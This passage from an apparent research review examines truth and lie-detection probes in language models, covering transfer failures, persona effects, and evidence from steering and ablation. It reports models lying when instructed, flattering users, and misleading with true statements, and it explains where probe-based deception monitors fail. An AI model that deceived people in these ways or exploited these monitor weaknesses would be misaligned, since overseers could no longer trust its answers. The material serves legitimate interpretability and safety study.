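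The researchers suggest that this change could help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but post-training might change the activations and the behaviour separately. A lie-detection probe trained on plain facts could miss flattery in the chat models that people use, so developers should retest probes after further training.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

A truth signal may also weaken when the same facts appear in unusual wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on statements they had altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

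The unfamiliarity of the altered text was measured by its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A check on OLMo, whose training data are public, confirmed that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in those data.

On simple true and false statements, linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The AUROC also fell with non-linear probes and when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true. The decline was much steeper for MMLU questions than for the simple statements. It was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline of any model,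 so greater size did not prevent it either.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so they tested whether any probe could still separate true from false, not whether a direction transfers from ordinary to unusual wording. Failure on this test is more worrying for lie detection than failure to transfer, because retraining a probe cannot recover a signal that has disappeared from the activations.

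They conclude that models represent truth only for text that resembles their training data. But some of their alterations allow a simpler explanation. For example, a typo in "Paris" can prevent a model from recognising the city, which leaves it with no fact to check. Translation reduced the AUROC sharply while barely changing perplexity, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its effect either. Negation did no harm when the non-linear probe was trained on negated statements, which supports the view that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes and not from a missing truth signal.

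### When statements become harder to check

Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between the easier and harder tasks described earlier. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements transferred well to negated statements, to two statements joined by "and", and to claims about how many of two listed cities were in a country. It did much worse on such claims when they listed five or six cities.

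Training on a somewhat harder task did not solve the problem. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, while a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer counts were right, but the two-city direction captured very little of it. Even probes trained on the task itself were less accurate with three cities than with two, though accuracy fell little further with four or five.

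Probes trained on sums also transferred poorly to longer sums. In this model, a probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The one-step probe did better on simple facts than on longer sums, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. The poor transfer from bare sums to facts described earlier therefore applies to two-step sums.

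Poulis and colleagues attribute the limit to the need to compute and store intermediate results. The two-city task may also be a different kind of task from the longer ones, since the model can judge it without counting. A direction for "everything on the list matches" would work on the two-city task but fail on a list of five cities where two are in France. Harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

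The limit on counting appeared in all four models tested, none of them large. The tests also covered only the last token of the prompt, before the model could write out any working. A larger model, or one that reasons step by step before answering, might represent the truth of a five-city count much more clearly.

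## Telling truth apart from what the context or the speaker assumes

A direction that transfers to new topics might still track something other than fact. It could track what the model believes, what most people believe, or what holds in the text that the model is reading. These differ only in certain cases:

| Statement | In fact | Model's belief | Common opinion | In the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
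| "Paris is in France", on its own | True | True | True | – |
| A popular myth that the model does not share | False | False | True | – |
| A wrong capital that the model has learned | False | True | False | – |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in a story set there | False | False | False | True |

Test sets consist mostly of clear-cut statements, because harder cases often lack an undisputed label. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" as examples of harder cases.

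### When an internal state counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. They imagine someone who makes excellent stock predictions just by reversing every tip from an uncle who is always wrong. These predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks according to his own forecasts. Similarly, training rewards a probe for extracting correct labels from activations, whether or not the model uses the same information in the same way.

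They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents truth:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about truth.
- **Use:** the model uses the pattern to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong.

A high probe score shows only that the information is present. Testing the other two conditions requires interventions and cases where the model is mistaken, both described earlier.

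Logical consistency is not enough to identify beliefs either. Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS, the label-free method based on consistency, on plain statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b. At layer 56, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. These scores are almost perfectly consistent, but the probe was only 57% accurate because it had mostly learned to detect negation. Stricter logical tests would rule out that shortcut, but not the other consistent sets of opinions that worry Farquhar and colleagues.

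Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" that combine words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan compared a model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge without believing anything. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these critics confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Likewise, distinguishing truth from falsehood may help a model predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the "parrot" objection and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

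These replies weaken a general argument against beliefs in language models, but they don't show that any particular model has beliefs or that a truth direction represents them. Levinstein and Herrmann treat the question as largely empirical.

### Putting a premise before a statement

A belief should change in response to relevant information and stay the same otherwise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the outputs of truth probes behave this way. Its experiment is also the main evidence on whether truth directions respond to entailment between sentences.

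Each prompt contained one or more premises followed by a hypothesis. The material came from two datasets:

- **EntailmentBank** has school science questions with supporting facts. One question asks whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises place New York in the northern hemisphere and December in its winter. They support the answer "December" and contradict "June".
- **SNLI** has descriptions of pictures. If a picture shows four children playing in water, it follows that the children are wet. The model never sees the picture, so it has to rely on the premise.

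Every sentence ended by calling a claim "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers could affirm or deny it by changing one word. They read the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis. Some probes saw only hypotheses in training, while others saw hypotheses after an affirmed premise. The table shows the average probability of truth that logistic regression probes gave to hypotheses in Llama-2-7B, at the layer with the best accuracy:

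| Dataset | Premises in training? | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The EntailmentBank results suggest sensitivity to entailment, but other explanations are possible. The supported hypotheses are also the correct answers, so a probe can score them highly without using the premises. The correctness of the answers cannot explain why denying a premise changes the scores. However, the premises are true, so denying one puts a falsehood in the prompt, and false context can lower a model's confidence in whatever follows. Lower confidence would explain why both groups of scores move towards 0.5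 after a denial.

SNLI avoids this problem because the model has no information about whether a description of an unseen picture is false. When the training data included premises, affirming a premise instead of denying it raised the score of supported hypotheses by 0.16 and lowered that of contradicted ones by the same amount, which is good evidence that the direction responds to how the two sentences are related. Without premises in training, both changes had the wrong sign. At a later layer, chosen for its low error scores, they had the right sign but were only 0.08 and 0.07 in size. The wording of an SNLI hypothesis is also known to often give away its label, and a probe trained on hypotheses alone can exploit this.

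### Four ways to be inconsistent

Schouten and colleagues measured errors relative to the effect of the affirmed premise:

effect = p(hypothesis after affirmed premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 alone, 0.9 after a supporting premise, 0.6 after a denial of that premise, and 0.7 after an unrelated sentence. The effect is 0.4, and the errors are as follows:

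- **Nonsense error:** the size of the change caused by a premise made of random letters, divided by the size of the effect.
- **Unrelated error:** the same for an unrelated premise, here 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.
- **Denial error:** how far a denied premise moves the probability in the same direction as an affirmed one, here 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A move in the opposite direction counts as zero.
- **Assertion error:** the difference between affirming and denying the premise, here 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

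The last two errors test different kinds of belief. The denial error should be zero if the model treats the text as true, and the assertion error should be zero if the model's belief about the premise, such as whether December falls in New York's winter, doesn't depend on what the prompt claims. No probe can bring both errors to zero, since they always add up to at least 1.

| Dataset | Premises in training? | Nonsense | Unrelated | Denial | Assertion |
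|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI | No | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

When training included no premises, random letters changed the verdict about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error but left it large. The larger Llama-2-13B was not consistently better. Dividing by the premise's effect may exaggerate some errors, because a premise has little room to change the score of a hypothesis that is already near certain without it.

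On EntailmentBank, the low denial errors suggest that the probes' scores mostly followed what the text said. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened this tendency in the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B. On SNLI, denying a premise often moved the score in the same direction as affirming it, as if mentioning children in water made it more likely that the children were wet.

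The researchers also looked for a layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, and found none. Such a layer would have suggested that the model stores its own view separately from the text. They conclude that the probes are too incoherent to justify attributing beliefs to the models. The incoherence could come from the probes or from the models, although it appeared with several kinds of probe.

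### Changing a premise inside the model

In the same study, Schouten and colleagues tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the hypothesis that follows. In Llama-2-13B, they subtracted a truth direction from the activations of affirmed EntailmentBank premises in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then measured the hypothesis with a probe for the same direction.

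As predicted, the intervention made supported hypotheses less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, roughly a third of the effect of changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the prompt's premise. That edit lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by about 28 points, measured with a difference-of-means probe at its most accurate layer. The logistic regression direction had less effect than the difference-of-means direction or a new label-free direction.

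This suggests that the model uses information along the direction when it processes later sentences. But the study compared truth directions only with one another, not with random directions of the same length. The intervention may also work by making "correct" look more like "incorrect", without changing a more general representation of truth. The experiment measured only a probe score, so it does not show that the model's answers would change.

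### How context rotates and stretches truth vectors

A passage placed before a statement could change the truth direction itself, as well as the statement's position along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured this in four models by telling each one to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, the study subtracted the activation just before a false reply from the activation just before a true one:

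v = a_true − a_false

It then measured the angle between the vector with context, v_c, and the one without, v_n, and compared their lengths:

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

The angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. It never reached zero in any model. In three of the four models, it rose again in later layers when the passage contradicted the model's presumed knowledge. In Llama's final layer, contradictory passages rotated the vector 22 degrees more than strings of random letters did, compared with 2 degrees more for passages that agreed with that knowledge.

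The changes in length were smaller and less consistent. In the final layer, relative magnitude ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across models and datasets. Because the measure squares the lengths, a value of 1.34 means the vector grew by only about 16%.

These figures measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. They don't show that a representation of truth rotates, because neither measure depends on which statements are true. With or without context, v is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. Swapping all the truth labels would therefore reverse both vectors and leave the angle and the ratio unchanged. Contradictory passages clearly affect the difference between preparing to support and preparing to refute, but this effect may or may not involve the model's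 judgement of the facts.

### Telling a model to lie

An instruction to lie separates truth from the answer the model is about to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, and one did neither. A model that always obeyed the deceptive prompt would be almost 0% accurate. The table gives the accuracies on simple affirmative statements:

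| Model | Told to be honest | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

Long and colleagues write that all the models readily followed the instruction to lie, but Mistral hardly changed its answers. They analyzed activations in the two models that lied most reliably, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under every prompt, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal remains under the instruction to lie, and that later layers reverse the answer.

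The probes don't settle this, because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents truth and the second represents the upcoming answer:

| Prompt | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Deceptive | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on the deceptive prompt can predict the answer perfectly from either coordinate, by reversing the truth or by reading the answer directly. A difference-of-means probe trained on the honest prompt uses the direction (1, 1), which weights truth and the answer equally and so gives every activation under the deceptive prompt a score of zero. To isolate truth, researchers need to train on both prompts with factual labels, which gives the direction (1, 0). Labelling each activation by the upcoming answer gives (0, 1). The choice of label also mattered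 for the expectation-inverted lies described earlier, where the honest reply was the false one.

Mallen and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob comes closer to the missing test. Its results support the idea that a model can still carry a factual signal internally when it gives a false answer.

Long and colleagues found clearer changes with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, average features differed sharply between the deceptive and honest prompts around layers 10 to 15, and much less between the honest and neutral prompts. Some features consistently flipped between honest and deceptive prompts, but they could represent the instruction to lie rather than the truth of the statement. The study therefore showed that the models' answers and some of these features flipped, but it did not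 measure whether a truth direction did.

Even a probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. For example, someone who broke a vase this morning might answer a question about it with "I was out all afternoon." The reply is true, so a probe that looks for false statements would not flag it.

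### Why tests need models with known beliefs

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know that the model believes the opposite of what it says. They often train a model to give false answers. But training it to answer that Paris is in Italy might teach it to lie or might change what it believes about Paris. If a probe then scores the answer as true, it has either missed a lie or correctly read a new belief. A low score is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the model believes.

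Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that many existing models trained for such tests do not verifiably hold the required beliefs. They built 13 new models, checked each one's hidden belief in its written reasoning, and confirmed that the belief carried over to tasks outside the model's training. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. Checking written reasoning favours beliefs that a model puts into words, so it may miss beliefs that affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

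Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing a game of chance in the prompt as a simpler way to control what a model should believe. If the prompt says an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, a model that accepts the description should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. This would also test whether a probe can detect uncertainty, but it would not reveal what the model believes apart from the text.

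### A sentence about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can capture truth exactly, even with ideal training data. Jansma adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. For example, a probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE must mislabel the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

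1. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence describes the output incorrectly. The sentence is false, so the probe is wrong.
2. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly. The sentence is true, so the probe is wrong again.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If its score is x, it should also be 1 − x, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5." Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so its score should be 1, and any other score makes it false, so its score should be 0.

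The argument is sound, and it rules out a probe that gives a correct verdict on every sentence, including sentences about its own output. But it has little to do with directions. As Jansma notes, it applies equally to non-linear probes. It also applies to people, since nobody can correctly answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?"

A probe that is allowed to abstain can avoid misclassifying such sentences, but it will leave some true ones unclassified. A second probe can correctly classify a sentence about the first, because the first probe's output is a fact that anyone can check. The argument also doesn't rule out a probe that is right about every sentence on cities, medicines or sums, since the truth of those sentences doesn't depend on the probe's output.

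Jansma also built a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B from 120 labelled sentences. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern, but it correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem. On 36 ordinary held-out sentences, it was 94% accurate. Its only mistakes were in arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". The diagonal argument does not explain these mistakes.

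## Testing whether the model uses a truth direction

A probe can classify statements correctly even if the model never uses the information the probe relies on. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the model computes its answer only from the second coordinate. A probe can read truth perfectly from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate would not change any of the model's answers. The residual stream can easily carry such unused information from layer to layer.

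*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. After training with rewards for playing this way, Gemma-2-9B answered falsely every time a rival asked. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover the true bit from the final layer, with an AUROC of 1.000. No layers remain after that point, only the step that turns the activation into next-word probabilities, so the readable truth can't have determined the answer on its own. (The probe may simply have read a retained copy of the bit stated in the prompt.)

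### What steering and ablation each test

Steering tests whether moving a model's activations along a direction is enough to change its answers. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to test whether the model needs it.

Increasing a model's activation along a direction and removing that direction can give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses it. Suppose a model represents truth along two directions and answers "true" when activation along either one is high. Increasing activation along one direction can turn a "false" answer into a "true" one, but removing that direction may change nothing because the other direction still carries the information.

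Ordinary ablation sets the score along the direction to zero, which may be far from any normal value. If true statements score about 52 and false ones about 48, a score of zero could disrupt the model for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on a language to write in, uses a gentler version:

x′ = x − ((x − μ)·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation, so every statement in the example would score about 50. Both versions remove the difference between 52 and 48, but the second leaves the activations in their usual range.

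### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark measured how far steering moves a model from treating a statement as false to treating it as true. Let G be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. The normalised indirect effect for false statements is

effect = (G for steered false statements − G for false statements) / (G for true statements − G for false statements)

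Suppose the gap is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering the false statements raises their gap to 0.4. The effect is (0.4 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.75, so steering closed three quarters of the distance between the two groups. An effect of 0 means steering didn't change the gap, and 1 means the model called the false statements TRUE as confidently as it did the true ones. For the opposite test, researchers subtract the direction from the model's activations on true statements and swap the two groups in the formula.

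Marks and Tegmark tested this on Spanish translations. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, then the statement to be judged, then "This statement is:". They changed the activations at the end of the statement, where patching had shown a large effect, and left the position where the model answers untouched. None of the directions came from translation statements:

| Direction computed from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
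|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
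| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

This is the best-known evidence that models use truth directions. A vector computed from sentences about cities changed the model's verdicts on sentences about Spanish words, both from true to false and from false to true. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes this as more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy. The evidence is also stronger because Marks and Tegmark computed the directions from statements with no question attached. A vector taken from the answer position might only have pushed the model towards the word "TRUE".

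Logistic regression may have done poorly in the 13B model partly because its vector was shorter than the difference of means vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. For the difference of means, that vector is the difference itself, d. For any other direction w, the vector's length is the length of d multiplied by the cosine between w and d. If the cosine were 0.3, the logistic regression vector would be only 30% as long as d. Comparing the methods at equal lengths would show how much this affected the result. In the 70B model, the two methods had similar effects when the directions came from the cities dataset.

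The effect of the "likely" direction is harder to reconcile with the claim that steering shows how a model represents truth. Its difference-of-means vector had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 from cities, although probes trained on the same text classify truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translation statements are nearly always more probable than false ones. The vector may have made the false translations look like probable text, which the model then labeled TRUE. Steering negated translations, where truth and probability conflict, would help show whether the vector acts on truth or on probability. The "likely" direction was much less effective at making the model label true statements FALSE, particularly in the 70B model, so the truth directions have some advantage over it.

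Adding "smaller than" statements about numbers to the training data also made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it weakened steering with the difference of means, reducing the effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

### Steering towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to get a model to say true things, rather than to judge a given statement differently. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs along a truth direction while the model generated text. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model.

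The directions came from TruthfulQA too, so the improvement may not carry over to other questions. A vector that only made the model more likely to deny things could also raise the score, since many correct answers are denials.

Later experiments have used more models. *The Confidence Manifold* computed a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer six models on the other 617. Its measure of how specific the effect was to that direction was at least 4 percentage points in every model, which is modest. The study marked an answer as correct if it shared more words with the accepted answers than with the wrong ones. This rule can easily misjudge a paraphrase.

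Steering had a much larger effect in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For three of the four models, it switched the verdict from true to false, or the reverse, in almost all cases. Qwen's verdicts switched less often, but they always switched when the prompt included a passage that contradicted what the model was presumed to know. However, the steering vectors came from activations just before a "true" or "false" reply, so they may have changed the model's reply without changing its assessment of the statement.

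### Accurate directions that steer badly

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether its general and domain-specific directions affect the answers a model gives. The test used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The researchers added a fixed multiple of a direction to the output of the MLP at layer 15 and measured the change in

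log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. If the correct answer was 10 times as likely as the wrong one, it became 10.5 times as likely with a domain-specific direction and 9.3 times with the general one.

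The researchers conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for steering it. One possible reason is that a general direction is only a sum of domain-specific directions, which the model uses separately. Another is that the general direction mixes facts with flattery, which would explain why the direction specific to flattering lies lowered the difference even more. The test questions were all factual, which favoured directions computed from facts.

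Such small effects are weak evidence for or against the model using a truth direction. They were largest when the model was already confident, at about +0.10 for the domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. When the model initially preferred the wrong answer, the directions made almost no difference. The improvements came from making wrong answers less likely, while the probability of the correct ones did not change.

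These results don't contradict those of Marks and Tegmark, because the two experiments gave the model different tasks. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a statement and asked whether it was true. The factual questions required the model to produce an answer, which it could do by retrieving a name without checking whether a complete statement was true.

A direction can even steer the model the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the difference-of-means direction separated questions about real things from questions about made-up ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with it should have made the model decline to answer questions about made-up things, but the model refused less and invented more. The study found signs that the direction reflected differences in prompt structure. A hand-picked direction worked better, reducing the share of invented answers from about 70% to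 40% without causing refusals on 50 questions about real things. The experiment was about existence rather than truth, but a truth direction computed from unbalanced prompts could fail in the same way.

The ablations by Tiwari and colleagues, described near the beginning, also need qualification. When they chose the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, ablating those that matter to both the probe and the model flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating those that matter mainly to the probe flipped 8.5%, a much narrower gap than in their main result. Ablating random components flipped 1.0%, so even the components that seemed to matter only to the probe had some influence on the answers.

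When prompts told the model to answer incorrectly, ablating the shared components did not make it more truthful. Its accuracy was 40% before the ablation and no higher afterwards. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The components had made the model more likely to answer "True", so removing them made it more likely to answer "False", regardless of whether the statement was true.

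### Playing a scholar from 1500

The strongest recent evidence against models using truth directions comes from Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models affirmed between 41% and 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. Truth probes' scores for these statements also shifted towards "true".

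Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods the model affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. If the persona worked by changing the model's internal verdict, and the verdict changed the answer, removing the directions should have removed most of the effect.

Ghosh then trained a truth probe at the position where the model answers. The probe's scores correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences. Most of the effect seems to come from something else in the activations at that position. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

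*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that truth probes give higher truth scores to falsehoods from the era of the character a model is playing than to other falsehoods on the same topics. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, so the truth probe was not just predicting what the character would say. Ghosh's ablations nonetheless suggest that the shift in the truth probe's scores has little effect on what the model then says.

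Ghosh's result is about what makes a persona change a model's answers. A model could use its truth direction when simply judging whether a statement is true, but rely on a separate representation of what a medieval scholar would say when playing one. This would still be a serious problem for lie detection, because the interesting cases are those where something other than the facts determines the answer.

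### What an ablation can leave behind

If an ablation has little effect, that is evidence that the model doesn't use the information about truth, but only if the ablation removed that information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that an ablation can easily leave it in place. Suppose y is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the model stores it twice, in the activation (y, y). A probe might use only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

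Removing the first coordinate doesn't show whether the model could do without the information, because the second coordinate still carries it. If the model also uses the second coordinate, its answers stay the same and the information looks unimportant. If it uses only the first, its answers break even though the information is still available.

As a test, Jiang trained new probes on the ablated activations of small models that tracked simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets were nested or whether a string of digits contained an odd number of 1s. The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. In a small transformer, ablating the probe's direction for bracket depth reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still scored 1.000. In a larger pretrained model, ablating the direction for odd and even counts reduced accuracy by only 0.02%.

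Jiang then removed one direction after another until new probes did no better than guessing. This reversed the results. The two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions reduced it by less than 3%. The 89% loss was in the model that the first ablation had barely affected.

None of these tasks involved truth, and the choice of direction makes a difference. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 2), and ablating it turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). As the earlier result on erasure implies, removing the difference between the group averages defeats every linear probe for that set of statements. Copies can still survive in three ways:

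- Other kinds of statement may have a different truth direction. One computed from plain facts may remove little of the truth signal from statements a model judges while playing a scholar.
- Attention can bring in a copy from a token position that the researchers did not change, and later layers can work out the truth again from the words of the statement.
- The activations may hold the information non-linearly, where linear probes cannot find it.

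Training a new probe on the persona prompts after the ablation would help to decide between two readings of Ghosh's result. If the probe couldn't identify which falsehoods the persona had made more acceptable, the small effect of the ablation would be good evidence that the model's answers don't depend on this information. If it could, the model might still be using a copy of the information that the ablation didn't remove.

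### Pushing activations too far

Steering has the opposite weakness, since it can produce an effect that would never occur naturally. Suppose true and false statements normally score between −3 and 3 along a direction. Adding 20 pushes an activation far outside the range that the later layers handled in training, so the model's answers may change because it is malfunctioning.

A vector no longer than the natural gap between true and false statements is safer, but adding it at several layers in a row can still move the activation too far. Adding the full gap at five layers moves the activation by five times the gap, unless the layers in between cancel some of the change. Marks and Tegmark added their vector to every activation in the group they had identified, so the total change was probably larger than the natural difference between a true and a false statement.

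Tiwari and colleagues measured how disruptive their ablations were. They interpreted a result only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time. Ablating the shared components removed 5.7% of the average activation's length and changed the next-word probabilities only slightly. These checks rule out a general breakdown, but not a subtler effect on something other than truth.

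### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a change of typical size can affect a model's output through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation along a chosen direction from one run of a model into another.

Consider an activation with three coordinates, in which y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones:

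- The first coordinate equals y, but no later layer reads it.
- The second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would multiply it by 2 if it changed.
- The third coordinate equals y, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so it equals y. Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0) from a true statement, (1, 0, 1), into a false one, (−1, 0, −1). The first two coordinates add up to 1 in the true statement and −1 in the false one, so the patch adds 1 to each of these coordinates in the false statement to make the sums match. This gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a true statement.

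The patch only seems to have found where the model stores truth, because the third coordinate, which the model uses, still marks the statement as false. Patching the first coordinate alone would do nothing because no layer reads it, and neither would patching the second alone, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching them together has an effect because the first coordinate, which differs between the runs, controls how far the patch moves the second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found directions of this kind in real language models, including in a factual recall task.

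Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. But the reply does not resolve the basic difficulty in the three-coordinate example, where the output is right even though the explanation is wrong.

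Truth directions computed as a difference of means are less prone to this problem. In the example, the average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 0, 2). The dormant coordinate is zero because it never varies. The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search can select a dormant pathway as easily as a natural one.

### One vector that steers four tasks

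Hewitt uses a search of this kind to challenge the idea that a direction has one fixed meaning. In an experiment published in November 2026, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards only one of four tasks at a time, such as writing with a negative sentiment, depending on how strongly the vector is added. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

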